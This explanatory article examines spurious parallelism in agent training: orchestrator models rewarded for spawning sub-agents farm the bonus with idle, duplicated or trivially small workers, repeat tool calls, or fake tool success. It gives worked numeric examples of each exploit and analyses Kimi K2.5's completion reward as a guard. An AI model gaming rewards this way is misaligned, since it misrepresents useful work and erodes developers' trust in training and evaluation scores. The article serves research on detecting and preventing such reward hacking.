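# Spurious parallelism: how rewards for spawning sub-agents are gamed, and how completion rewards guard against it

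## Background: how a model is trained to delegate work

Spurious parallelism is a fault in which a language model launches many helper models without dividing its task among them in any useful way. It can appear when developers train a model to delegate by adding a bonus to its training score for launching helpers, because the launches alone raise the score. The Kimi Team (2026) named the fault in *Kimi K2.5*, their technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. To guard against it, they pair the bonus with a second reward for sub-tasks that the helpers complete.

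### The orchestrator and its sub-agents

A language-model agent works in steps. At each step the model writes text, which may include a call to a tool such as a web search. At the next step it reads the tool's result along with the earlier text. This accumulated text is the model's context, which has a limited length. Suppose a user asks for a table of 40 companies showing each company's founding year, headquarters, chief executive, revenue and number of employees. A single agent would look up these 200 facts more or less one after another, and by the thirtieth company its context would be full of text from researching the first 29.

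The alternative is to split the job. A model called the orchestrator divides the task, launches sub-agents and combines their results. Each sub-agent, or worker, is a separate model instance with its own context and one piece of the task. The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* has two tools for this. One creates a sub-agent from a name and a system prompt, which is a standing description of the worker's role. The other assigns the worker a task in ordinary prose. For the company table, the orchestrator might create a "company researcher" and send out assignments such as "Find the founding year, headquarters, chief executive, latest annual revenue and number of employees of Siemens, with a source for each."

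In the table-filling system described in *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a sub-agent's context starts with general instructions and its own sub-task, without the orchestrator's reasoning or the other sub-agents' assignments. The sub-agent searches, opens pages and finishes with a short report. The software strips out the sub-agent's reasoning and returns only this report to the orchestrator. The orchestrator waits until all the sub-agents in a round have finished, reads their reports, and then either launches another round or writes the table.

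Some of the work has to happen in order. The instructions in *WideSeek-R1* include a worked example of building a table of the ten richest people from China and the ten richest from the United States on the 2025 Forbes list. The first round uses two sub-agents, one per country, to find the names. The next two rounds use ten sub-agents each, the most the system allows at once, to find every person's birth year and university. Under the same limit, the orchestrator could cover 40 companies in four rounds by giving each sub-agent one company, or in one round by giving each sub-agent four, and it has to choose between such plans.

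Much depends on the messages between the lead agent and its sub-agents. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which an assignment contains a bounded objective, the relevant evidence gathered so far and the constraints still open. A report contains findings, citations and remaining uncertainties. Separate contexts keep out clutter, but they also make errors harder to catch. *PARSER* (2026) describes a system whose sub-agents each read one chunk of a long document. In one example, the lead agent accepted a short, confident, wrong answer from one sub-agent although another had returned evidence against it. The lead agent had no access to the passage behind either report.

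When the division of labour works, the gains can be large. *Kimi K2.5* reports that sub-agents raised the item F1 score on WideSearch, a benchmark of table-filling tasks, from 72.7% to 79.0% and cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5. Item F1 counts each cell of the table and penalises both wrong and missing cells.

### Learning from whole attempts

Developers can use reinforcement learning to teach a model to delegate. The model makes attempts, receives scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer. The training software runs several rollouts for the same prompt and gives each a single score. The task reward is the part of that score that measures the quality of the final result. When the result is a table, this might be item F1.

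A score of 0.6 says little by itself, since the prompt may be easy or hard. The software therefore compares each rollout with the others in its group:

advantage = reward − group mean

Here is an invented group of four attempts at the company table.

| Attempt | How the model worked | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alone | 0.62 | +0.07 |
| 2 | Alone | 0.58 | +0.03 |
| 3 | Launched sub-agents | 0.40 | −0.15 |
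| 4 | Alone | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The group mean is 0.55. The update makes the model's text from attempts 1, 2 and 4 somewhat more probable and its text from attempt 3 less probable. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update changes these probabilities. *Kimi K2.5* uses the plain difference between the reward and the group mean. Many other systems also divide this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which puts groups with wide and narrow spreads on a common scale. This variant is part of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, and both *WideSeek-R1* and *From Delegation to Coordination* use it.

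The formula gives each rollout a single advantage, so training pushes every decision in it, good or bad, in the same direction. It also compares only the attempts the model made. If the model had worked alone in all four attempts, the group would have contained no information about sub-agents.

### Serial collapse

In the invented group, the only attempt that delegated ranked last. This is plausible early in training, because delegating well requires the model to divide the task in the right places, write assignments that make sense to a reader with no background, and reconcile reports that disagree. A model that has not practised these skills can easily do worse by delegating than by working alone.

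Measurements show this early penalty for delegating in some models and tasks but not others. Two studies used BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. Wu and colleagues found that Ling-3-Flash, before they trained it, answered 59.0% of questions correctly alone and 58.0% with sub-agents. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from 23.22% alone to 21.64% with sub-agents. These drops are small, so the safer reading is that delegation added work without improving accuracy. Larger models did gain in the first study; DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, rose from 67.4% to 75.3%. Table-filling suits delegation so well that even an untrained small model can benefit. In *WideSeek-R1*, Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% alone and 31.2% as a team, though its performance began to fall once the number of parallel workers reached ten.

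Even where delegation is a good idea, a failed attempt provides little information for training. Suppose attempt 3 scored 0.40 because the assignments did not specify a financial year, so the workers returned revenues from different years. The update discourages the poor wording, but it also discourages the sound decision to split the work. In its announcement of K2.5, Kimi calls the feedback from independently running sub-agents "delayed, sparse, and non-stationary", meaning that it arrives late, there is little of it, and its meaning shifts during training. According to the announcement, a run can involve up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. In a survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues that a single score at the end of such a long run provides little evidence about any one decision.

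The early losses then become self-reinforcing. Suppose the model delegates in 2% of its attempts and each group has eight attempts. About 15% of groups will contain at least one attempt that delegated. If a few bad results push the rate down to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups will. Zhang describes the problem more generally. Measuring the value of launching a sub-agent at a given point requires results from that same point both with and without the launch, and a model that always makes the same choice produces no data on the alternative. A model that never launches sub-agents therefore gets no chance to improve at using them.

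In this outcome, called serial collapse, the orchestrator ends up doing everything itself and stops exploring delegation. *Kimi K2.5* describes it as a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes performance worse even though a quite different way of working would be better. Kimi's announcement calls it a common failure. Neither document shows a training run that collapsed, so the support for this mechanism is argument and the developers' word, along with indirect evidence from the benchmark figures above.

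Working alone is sometimes the right choice rather than a symptom of collapse. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Use Subagents* that sub-agents tend to help when a task splits into loosely connected parts, while a single agent often does better on tightly coupled work. The table of 40 companies is easy to divide among sub-agents because nothing about one company depends on another, but a collapsed orchestrator still works on it alone.

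### Why developers freeze the sub-agents

The sub-agents are also language models and could be trained on the same scores, but often they are not. In *Kimi K2.5*, the sub-agents are fixed copies from earlier points in the model's training, and the updates change only the orchestrator. Training treats a sub-agent's report like a page returned by a search engine, as something the orchestrator reads and responds to. *E³-Orch* (2026) uses the same setup with a different reward, and Zhang's survey describes frozen sub-agents as the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice.

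The main reason is that the team's result doesn't show how much credit each worker deserves. Even if the finished table is almost entirely right, one of the 40 workers may have invented a revenue figure that the orchestrator noticed and replaced. If the table is mostly wrong, 30 workers may have done their jobs perfectly while the orchestrator pasted their answers into the wrong columns. Giving every worker the team's score would reward the invented figure in the first case and punish 30 good reports in the second.

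Wu and colleagues had a language model judge each sub-agent report in a system that answered 72.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly. The judge rated about 27% of the reports helpful, 13% harmful, and the rest neutral. It had instructions to choose "neutral" when in doubt, so the helpful and harmful shares are probably on the low side. The published figures do not separate successful rollouts from failed ones. Still, because the system was usually right, many of the harmful reports must have come from teams that succeeded or contributed to avoidable failures, and the team's score does not distinguish the two cases.

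*Kimi K2.5* gives instability as the other reason for freezing the workers. When the orchestrator and workers are trained together, the orchestrator has to adapt to workers whose behaviour keeps changing. Frozen workers don't change, so the training can separate skill at coordination from skill at execution.

The most obvious drawback of freezing the workers is that they never improve. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu and colleagues trained both roles together, then swapped the trained model into one role at a time. Each role on its own gave a similar gain in item F1, and the two together gave the most, so training only the orchestrator would have missed part of that gain. But training both roles brought the full credit problem, because every agent received the same advantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this signal cannot be used to distinguish poor orchestration from a worker's mistake. Wu and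 colleagues tried both arrangements from the same starting accuracy of 72.50%. Accuracy fell to 70.39% with frozen sub-agents and to 71.00% when every agent trained on a shared score. On this evidence, neither choice is safe by default, and the difference between them is too small to count heavily against freezing.

### Paying for delegation

Freezing the workers makes the orchestrator's task steadier, but it doesn't make the orchestrator try delegating. Developers encourage delegation in several ways. *WideSeek-R1* gives its lead agent only one tool, which launches sub-agents, so the lead agent cannot run the searches itself. *Kimi K2.5* lets the orchestrator search alone, but its developers wrote training tasks too broad or too deep for one agent to finish easily within its limits on steps and tool calls. The prompts never tell the model to work in parallel. The developers also changed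 the reward.

An auxiliary reward is one that developers add to the task reward to encourage a particular behaviour. *WideSeek-R1* gives a small one of 0.05 to any rollout that uses a browsing tool at least once. *Kimi K2.5* has two, one for launching sub-agents and one for the sub-tasks they complete, and both shrink to zero by the end of training.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage. A model can learn it without intending to, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it serves the reward's purpose.

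The invented group shows why a developer who fears serial collapse might reward delegation. Suppose launching sub-agents adds 0.3 to an attempt's reward. Attempt 3, the only one that delegated, rises from 0.40 to 0.70, and the group mean rises to 0.625. Attempt 3's advantage goes from −0.15 to +0.075 and is now the only positive one in the group. The next update makes delegation more likely, even though attempt 3 still produced the worst table.

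## How a reward for spawning is farmed

In that group, attempt 3 would have earned the same 0.3 if its sub-agents had never opened a web page. The bonus depends only on the launch, so an orchestrator can collect it without delegating any work. This is reward farming, which means repeating an easy action because it earns a reward, whether or not it helps the task.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An orchestrator that works alone succeeds 60% of the time. If it divides the task sensibly among 4 workers, it succeeds 70% of the time. It can also launch 20 workers, the most the system allows, tell them to stand by, and do the task itself, which still succeeds 60% of the time. The developers add a spawn reward equal to the number of workers divided by 20, with a weight of 0.3.

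| Strategy | Workers | Expected task reward | Weighted spawn reward | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Useful split | 4 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Idle workers | 20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The bonus increases the useful split's lead over working alone, as the developers hoped. But it also makes spawning idle workers score higher than both, and training shifts the model towards whatever scores best on average.

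To see when this happens in general, let p stand for a strategy's success rate, n for its number of workers and N for the maximum number of workers. Farming beats the useful split when

weight × (n_idle − n_split) / N > p_split − p_idle

The left side is the extra bonus from the idle workers, and the right side is the task reward that the orchestrator gives up by not splitting the work. In the example, 0.24 is greater than 0.10. The two strategies would tie at a weight of 0.125. At a weight of 0.3, the orchestrator would score as well as with the useful split even if the idle workers distracted it enough to lower its success rate to 46%.

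A weight below 0.125 therefore looks safe, but it may be too small to encourage delegation. Developers add the bonus because an untrained orchestrator often delegates badly. Suppose that early in training its attempts at a four-way split succeed only 50% of the time. The bonus for 4 workers then has to exceed 0.10 to make these attempts score higher than working alone, which takes a weight of more than 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, the idle workers earn 1.10. No weight works at this stage, because as long as honest delegation does worse than working alone and idle workers do no harm, the right side of the condition is negative, and idle workers earn more than honest delegation at any positive weight.

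An orchestrator can also combine the two strategies. With 4 useful workers and 16 idle ones, it would earn 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00, the highest total available. Each additional worker adds 0.015, so launching one raises the total if it lowers the success rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. This padding is harder to spot than pure idleness because the answers are good and only the compute use is too high. A model can find pure idleness sooner, though, because launching idle workers takes no skill.

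Comparing rollouts within groups strengthens the effect on easy prompts. If the model succeeds on a prompt 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight rollouts contain only successes. In those groups, every rollout gets the same task reward, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. The spawn reward is the only remaining difference, so the whole update pushes the model towards launching more workers. The same happens on prompts so hard that every rollout fails.

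### Forms of spurious parallelism

Spurious parallelism, which Zhang calls pseudo-parallelism, takes several forms, and which of them pay depends on what the developers measure:

- A **count** reward depends on the number of workers launched, as in the example above.
- A **concurrency** reward depends on how many workers are active at the same time.
- A **speedup ratio** divides the total work of all the agents by the longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ThreadWeaver*, reward a close relative of this ratio.

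*Kimi K2.5* calls its spawn reward an "instantiation reward" but gives no formula. The name suggests that the reward counts spawned sub-agents, whereas Zhang describes it as a reward for speedup over a serial baseline. It is therefore unclear which of the following exploits would have worked on it.

Idle workers directly raise a count of spawned sub-agents. They also raise measured concurrency if the software treats a worker as active from its launch until its report. They barely affect the speedup ratio because they do little work. If the orchestrator takes 100 steps and 20 workers take one step each, the total is 120 steps and the longest chain is 101, for a ratio of about 1.2.

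Duplicated assignments are more effective. An orchestrator might ask 20 workers to find the same company's revenue, perhaps in slightly different words. If each takes 30 steps, the total is 600 steps, the longest chain is 30, and the ratio between them is 20. A single agent would also have finished in 30 steps, so the apparent twentyfold speedup saves no time. Developers cannot simply forbid repetition, because two workers on the same question can check each other's answers.

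Splitting a task into trivially small pieces is a less clear-cut case because it can speed up the job. In the table of 40 companies from the previous section, suppose a worker needs three steps to find a company's annual report and one more for each of the five facts. With one worker per company, each worker takes 8 steps and the total is 320. With one worker per fact, each takes 4 steps, but the total rises to 800 because five workers now look for each report. Ignoring the orchestrator's own steps and any limit on the number of workers, the job finishes in half the time but takes two and a half times as many steps, and the ratio rises from 40 to 200.

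Some tasks have stages that must run in order. Suppose the orchestrator needs to know who founded a company, which university the founder attended and when that university opened. It launches one worker for each question at the same time. The second worker can't see the first one's answer, so it has to identify the founder itself, and the third has to repeat both earlier stages. If each stage takes 10 steps, the workers take 10, 20 and 30 steps. The ratio of total steps to the longest worker's steps is 60 / 30 = 2, although a single agent would also have needed 30 steps. Launching the workers one after another would raise the number of workers but not the ratio.

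| Form | Count | Concurrency | Speedup ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle workers | Rises | Rises if waiting workers count as active | Barely changes |
| Duplicated assignments | Rises | Rises | Rises steeply |
| Trivially small pieces | Rises | Rises | Rises by more than the time saved |
| Sequential work, launched together | Rises | Rises | Rises if workers repeat earlier stages |
| Sequential work, launched in turn | Rises | Stays at one | Stays at about one |

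A count is the easiest of these measures to farm, since every form of spurious parallelism raises it. Rewarding a speedup ratio removes most of the gain from idle workers but encourages duplicated work. Lian and colleagues discuss this risk for their own reward and report no clear evidence that it occurred.

Deployed coding agents show some of the same patterns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with sub-agents switched on and off. They read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents switched on and labelled 804 instances of coordination failure. In 47 of these, the work looked parallel but its critical part remained sequential. In another 154, which they call fan-out budget exhaustion, the agent spread its budget over its sub-agents and left too little for critical work. In 24.3% of its runs, Codex launched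 sub-agents but never had two active at once, which would earn a count reward but not a concurrency reward. Switching sub-agents on increased average running time in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark.

In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. It assigned the program's subcommands to 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds, and then waited for all of them to finish. Only two had reported back when time ran out, and the resulting program passed 92 of 440 tests. Kimi Code divided the work sensibly but planned badly for the deadline, so this was not spurious parallelism. The spawn reward in the worked example would still have given it the full 0.30.

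Li and colleagues studied finished products rather than training runs. Their results show that these patterns occur in practice, but a spawn reward may have had nothing to do with them.

### Reward shaping and its limits

Researchers in reinforcement learning met the same problem in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal without penalising it for turning back, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Shaping*, describe a robot soccer player with an extra reward for getting the ball. It "vibrates", touching the ball again and again, and never tries to score.

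Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards a goal. Klassen gives a simple example of how it goes wrong. An agent moves along a line towards a goal that earns 100 points, and each step subtracts 1. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. The agent can repeat this forever and has no reason to reach the goal.

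The remedy is to charge for the step back what the designer paid for the step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus when the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

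F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal. A step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. These cancel over a round trip, which still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus.

Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policies are best. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over a whole rollout the bonuses add up to

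[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum. Without discounting, the theorem also requires the final state to have potential zero, so the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

They also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments, though not necessarily in all. A designer who wants to use such a bonus safely therefore needs further assumptions about the task.

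A reward for spawn count does not have the required form, a difference of potentials. The orchestrator gains 0.015 even when it launches a worker that stops without doing anything. A difference of potentials would give no reward in that case, because the state of the task is unchanged.

If the state includes the orchestrator's context, each launch changes the state, because the context records it. The developers could then set the potential to 0.015 times the number of workers launched so far, and each launch would raise it by 0.015. But the rollout has to end at potential zero, so the last step would have to subtract 0.015 for every worker, which the spawn reward never does.

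Suppose the developers did add the deduction. The rollout with 20 idle workers would collect 0.30 along the way and lose 0.30 at the end. The useful split would gain and lose 0.06, and the expected totals would return to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.60. Farming would no longer pay, but neither would the bonus encourage delegation. The same is true of every potential-based bonus when each rollout gets a single score. All the rollouts for a prompt start from the same state, so each receives −Φ(s₀), and so does the group mean:

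advantage = [reward − Φ(s₀)] − [group mean − Φ(s₀)] = reward − group mean

Dividing by the standard deviation makes no difference, because adding the same number to every reward leaves their spread unchanged. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) points out that when every rollout in a group has the same task reward, the advantages are all zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. A potential-based bonus cannot fix this, because the rewards are still identical after it is added.

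Potential-based shaping helps older methods because they learn from individual steps and estimate the reward still to come from each state. Parr notes that adding a potential Φ has the same effect as starting these estimates at Φ instead of zero, so a well-chosen potential gives the learner a head start. Training that only compares the scores of whole rollouts keeps no such estimates.

Developers who score whole rollouts therefore can't counter serial collapse with a bonus that keeps the 1999 guarantee, because such a bonus has no effect on training. An effective bonus has to change which rollouts score higher than others, and the guarantee doesn't cover a bonus that does this.

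### Parallel-R1: a measured case

*Kimi K2.5* gives no figures for spurious parallelism where it introduces the term. The closest measurements come from a simpler setting in *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to branch its reasoning on mathematics problems. When the model writes a special marker, it pauses its main line of reasoning, follows several paths side by side and summarises them before continuing. As with sub-agents, the designers must decide whether to reward the model for launching these paths, although the paths have no tools or separate assignments.

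Lian and colleagues compare three versions of this model in a table. The versions used parallel paths in 27.3%, 13.6% and 63.0% of samples and scored 19.4%, 18.3% and 16.3% on AIME24, a set of problems from a US mathematics competition. The version that used parallel paths most often was the least accurate. The table doesn't show how each version was rewarded, so it can't establish that a parallelism bonus lowered accuracy, and the original paper gives a more complicated account.

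| Version | Reward in the main training stage | Use of parallel paths | AIME24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Accuracy only | 27.3% | 19.4% |
| Unseen (S1) | Accuracy only | 13.6% | 18.3% |
| Unseen (S2) | Accuracy, plus a parallel bonus in 20% of steps | 63.0% | 16.3% |

The Seen version also went through an earlier training stage on easy problems, where it received +1 for a correct answer that included a parallel block and −1 for anything else. The two Unseen versions skipped this stage and used a modified architecture that prevents the paths from reading one another. A difference in results between Seen and either Unseen version could therefore come from any of several changes.

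The two Unseen versions differ only in their reward. For S2, Zheng and colleagues divided training into ten-step windows and rewarded accuracy alone in eight steps of each window. In the other two steps, a correct answer earned 1.2 if it included at least one parallel block and 1.0 if it did not. All other outputs scored −1, so a wrong answer could not earn the bonus.

This modest bonus raised the use of parallel paths from 13.6% to 63.0% but barely changed average accuracy, which went from 47.1% to 46.8%. Scores fell by 2.0 points on AIME24 and 2.2 on AMC23, another competition set, and rose by 1.3 on AIME25 and 1.9 on the MATH benchmark. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a two-point difference there is less than one problem.

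A version that Lian and colleagues leave out of their table is a stronger warning. Zheng and colleagues trained this version of the Unseen model with a reward aimed directly at parallel structure, and it used parallel paths in 80.3% of samples. It scored lower than the version trained only for accuracy on AMC23 (59.4% against 69.7%), AIME24 (15.2% against 18.3%) and MATH (81.7% against 82.6%), and the same on AIME25 (17.7%). Zheng and colleagues conclude that encouraging parallel structure without constraints can lead a model to put the form of its reasoning ahead of correctness.

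This comparison is good evidence that rewarding parallel structure can produce more of it and worse answers. It is weaker evidence for spurious parallelism, because it does not measure how many of the additional paths were redundant. It also gives only one result per reward, so it does not show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

Zheng and colleagues' figures are also relevant to serial collapse. They first trained the Unseen model on worked examples of parallel reasoning, after which it used parallel paths in 95.6% of samples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then reduced this to 13.6%, which shows that such a reward can greatly reduce a model's existing use of parallel paths. But average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 47.1% over the same period, so the model may just have dropped paths it didn't need.

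Zheng and colleagues also trained a model with the S2 reward for the first 200 steps and then with accuracy alone. The model used parallel paths less after the switch, while its accuracy on AIME25 kept improving and peaked at 25.6%, compared with 19.0% for the model trained with the S2 reward throughout. The comparison somewhat favors the model that switched, since 25.6% is the highest point on a curve. Still, the decline in parallel paths suggests that the bonus had led the model to use more of them than it needed for correct answers. Zheng and colleagues think the early exploration still helped by leading the model to strategies that it could later refine.

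They also found that the model placed its parallel blocks later in its solutions as training went on. They interpret this as a shift from searching for an answer to checking one the model had already found. A model given a bonus for including at least one block would get the same bonus even if the block checked nothing.

### Tool spam

Rewards for tool calls cause the same problem. Zhang describes a failure called tool spam, in which a model rewarded for successful calls makes many redundant ones. If each successful web search earns 0.01, a model that repeats the same search 30 times earns 0.30, as much as the orchestrator with 20 idle workers. The searches after the first return no new information.

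The size of the problem depends on whether the model is rewarded each time it repeats an action. *WideSeek-R1* awards its browsing bonus only once, so the model might make one pointless visit to a web page to earn it, but the bonus gives it no reason to make another.

Tool spam persists even when the reward depends on whether the call succeeds, because a repeated search succeeds as easily as a useful one. Zhang also lists fabricated tool success as a risk of such rewards, which would let the model earn the reward even when the call fails.

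## The completion reward in Kimi K2.5

Idle sub-agents are easier to detect than repeated tool calls because they leave their assigned tasks unfinished. The completion reward in *Kimi K2.5* relies on this difference.

### The formula

Moonshot calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. Each rollout receives this reward:

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

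Here x is the task, y is the solution, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two auxiliary rewards. The developers reduce both weights to zero over the course of training.

The last term, r_perf, is the task reward, which the Kimi Team calls the "task-level outcome". It measures the success and quality of the final solution. The team generally scores agentic tasks with fixed rules when software can check the answer, and uses language models to grade open-ended work.

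The first term, r_parallel, is the spawn reward, and its label is "instantiation reward". The Kimi Team added it to counter serial collapse.

The middle term, r_finish, deals with the side effect of the first. This "sub-agent finish rate" rewards the successful completion of assigned sub-tasks. The Kimi Team argue that it "enforces feasibility" and guides the orchestrator towards valid ways of dividing a task. To earn the reward, the orchestrator has to write assignments that are clear enough for a sub-agent to act on and small enough to fit within its limits.

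### The worked example with a completion reward

In the earlier example with up to 20 workers, the idle workers earned 0.90 and the useful split earned 0.76. Suppose the developers add a completion reward equal to the share of assigned sub-tasks that the workers finish, with a weight of 0.3, and that an orchestrator with no workers gets nothing from this term. In the useful split, 3 of the 4 workers finish, which adds 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225. The 20 idle workers finish nothing, so they add nothing.

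| Strategy | Task reward | Spawn reward | Completion reward | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.600 |
| Useful split | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.225 | 0.985 |
| 20 idle workers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Useful split plus 16 idle workers | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 1.045 |

The useful split now earns more reward than the idle workers, which were the easiest exploit. The orchestrator must give its workers tasks they can finish to also collect the completion reward.

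The reward favors the useful split because it depends on the share of sub-tasks finished rather than the number. If the developers instead divided the number of finished sub-tasks by the maximum of 20, the useful split would gain only 0.3 × 3/20 = 0.045. Its total would be 0.805, and spawning idle workers would still earn more.

To find the weight needed, let f stand for the share of sub-tasks that a strategy's workers finish. As before, p is the success rate, n the number of workers and N the maximum. The useful split beats the idle workers when

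λ₂ × (f_split − f_idle) > λ₁ × (n_idle − n_split) / N − (p_split − p_idle)

With the numbers above, 0.75 × λ₂ must exceed 0.24 − 0.10, so λ₂ must be above about 0.19. The requirement is higher early in training. If the four-way split succeeds only 50% of the time but its workers still finish 3 of 4 sub-tasks, it earns 0.785, which is less than the idle workers earn. It needs a λ₂ above about 0.45 to earn more. This is still an improvement over the spawn reward alone, which could not make those early attempts earn more than idle workers at any weight.

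Padding is harder to remove. In the last row of the table, an orchestrator does the useful split and also launches 16 idle workers. Its finish rate drops to 3 in 20, but the extra spawn reward outweighs this. The first few idle workers lower the total reward, and padding gives a higher total than the useful split alone only when there are at least 16 workers in all. A model that adds workers one at a time may therefore never learn the exploit, because its score would fall before it rose. With λ₂ above 0.4, even adding all 16 idle workers would lower the total reward.

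A large λ₂ can also discourage useful splitting early in training. Suppose λ₂ is 0.5 and the orchestrator hands the whole task to one worker, which always finishes and succeeds 60% of the time. The total is 0.60 + 0.015 + 0.50 = 1.115. The useful split earns only 0.935 early in training, and slightly more than the single worker (1.135) once the orchestrator has learned to do it well. The result depends on the balance between the finish rate, which favours a few safe assignments, and the spawn reward, which favours many workers.

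Moonshot AI seems to have had this outcome in mind. *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, its help page for the later model K2.6, describes serial collapse as handing everything to a single sub-agent, rather than as the orchestrator doing all the work itself. The spawn reward is meant to discourage both behaviors.

### What counts as finished

The example assumes the training software can detect whether a sub-task is finished, but the Kimi Team don't explain how.

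In one run from the paper's appendix, a user asked K2.5 to analyse 32 videos of *Black Myth: Wukong* gameplay, 24 hours of footage in all, and to build a web page about them. The orchestrator launched 32 sub-agents, one per video, and specified where to save their analyses. Software could count such a sub-task as finished when the sub-agent stops and reports back, when the file exists, or when the file describes the video correctly. Checking that the sub-agent has stopped takes almost no work, but checking that its description is correct could take nearly as much as the sub-task itself.

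The tool that assigns work has no field for a test of success, and it returns only one message when the worker is done. The training software has a "Judge" module for computing rewards, so the developers could have graded each sub-task separately, but they don't say whether they did.

Zhang interprets r_finish as a reward for all spawned sub-agents terminating, or ceasing to run. The Kimi Team's phrase "successful completion of assigned subtasks" suggests a stricter test. In the worked example, the guardrail works only under the stricter reading. If termination counts as completion, twenty workers that reply "Standing by" and stop add 0.30 to the idle strategy's reward, bringing it to 1.20, which is more than any row in the table.

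A termination test would still have some use. A worker with a limited number of steps may run out before it can report if its assignment is too large. Penalising this would push the orchestrator towards smaller assignments, which fits the Kimi Team's remark about feasibility, but the test would not show whether the assignments were worth doing.

Zhang's word "all" could also mean that every worker has to finish before the rollout earns any completion reward. The useful split with 3 of 4 finished would then get none and drop back to 0.76. A proportional reward is more likely, given the label "finish rate".

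The Kimi Team's explanation of r_finish makes more sense if r_parallel rewards launching sub-agents than if it rewards genuine speedup, which is Zhang's reading. They write that r_finish stops the orchestrator from inflating parallel metrics by creating too many sub-agents. A reward for genuine speedup would leave r_finish with little to prevent, because idle workers and duplicated work would earn nothing from it.

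The formula also doesn't specify r_finish when the orchestrator launches no sub-agents, since the finish rate would be zero divided by zero. The worked example set it to zero. If the software instead set it to one because nothing went unfinished, working alone would earn 0.90. The useful split would still earn more eventually, at 0.985, but its early attempts would earn only 0.785, so the completion reward would make serial collapse more likely.

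The Kimi Team publish neither the reward weights nor an exact formula for r_finish. They also report no ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what changes) and no measurement of how often spurious parallelism occurred with or without r_finish. Zhang concludes that outsiders can't reproduce PARL from the public material.

Other descriptions leave the completion reward out altogether. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions rewards for creating sub-agents and for solving problems correctly. The software package *open parl* implements a version with two terms:

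reward = λ · r_parallel + (1 − λ) · (success × quality)

In this version, λ starts at 0.1. If the spawn reward equals the number of workers divided by 20, and every success has a quality of 1, the useful split earns 0.65, slightly more than the 0.64 earned by the idle workers. But padding the useful split with 16 idle workers raises its reward to 0.73. A developer who relied on this version would therefore be training without the safeguard that the Kimi Team describe.

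### Moonshot's later accounts

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 to 300. Its help page describes the same three parts of the reward in plainer terms. Moonshot calls the exploit "fake parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates many meaningless sub-tasks to inflate its parallelism metrics, and presents the sub-task completion rate as a way of "avoiding empty headcount". The page gives no formula, weights or test of completion.

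The phrase "empty headcount" fits idle workers well but meaningless sub-tasks less well, because a worker can still complete them. The help page's definition of the problem therefore includes cases that the completion reward may not handle.

Moonshot has published less about how its next generation, Kimi K3, learned to delegate. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but does not mention a reward for sub-agents. According to Diogenes's study notes on the paper, Moonshot trained nine specialised models with reinforcement learning and then taught a single model to imitate them. The agentic training could have included spawn and completion rewards, but neither the abstract nor the notes show that it did.

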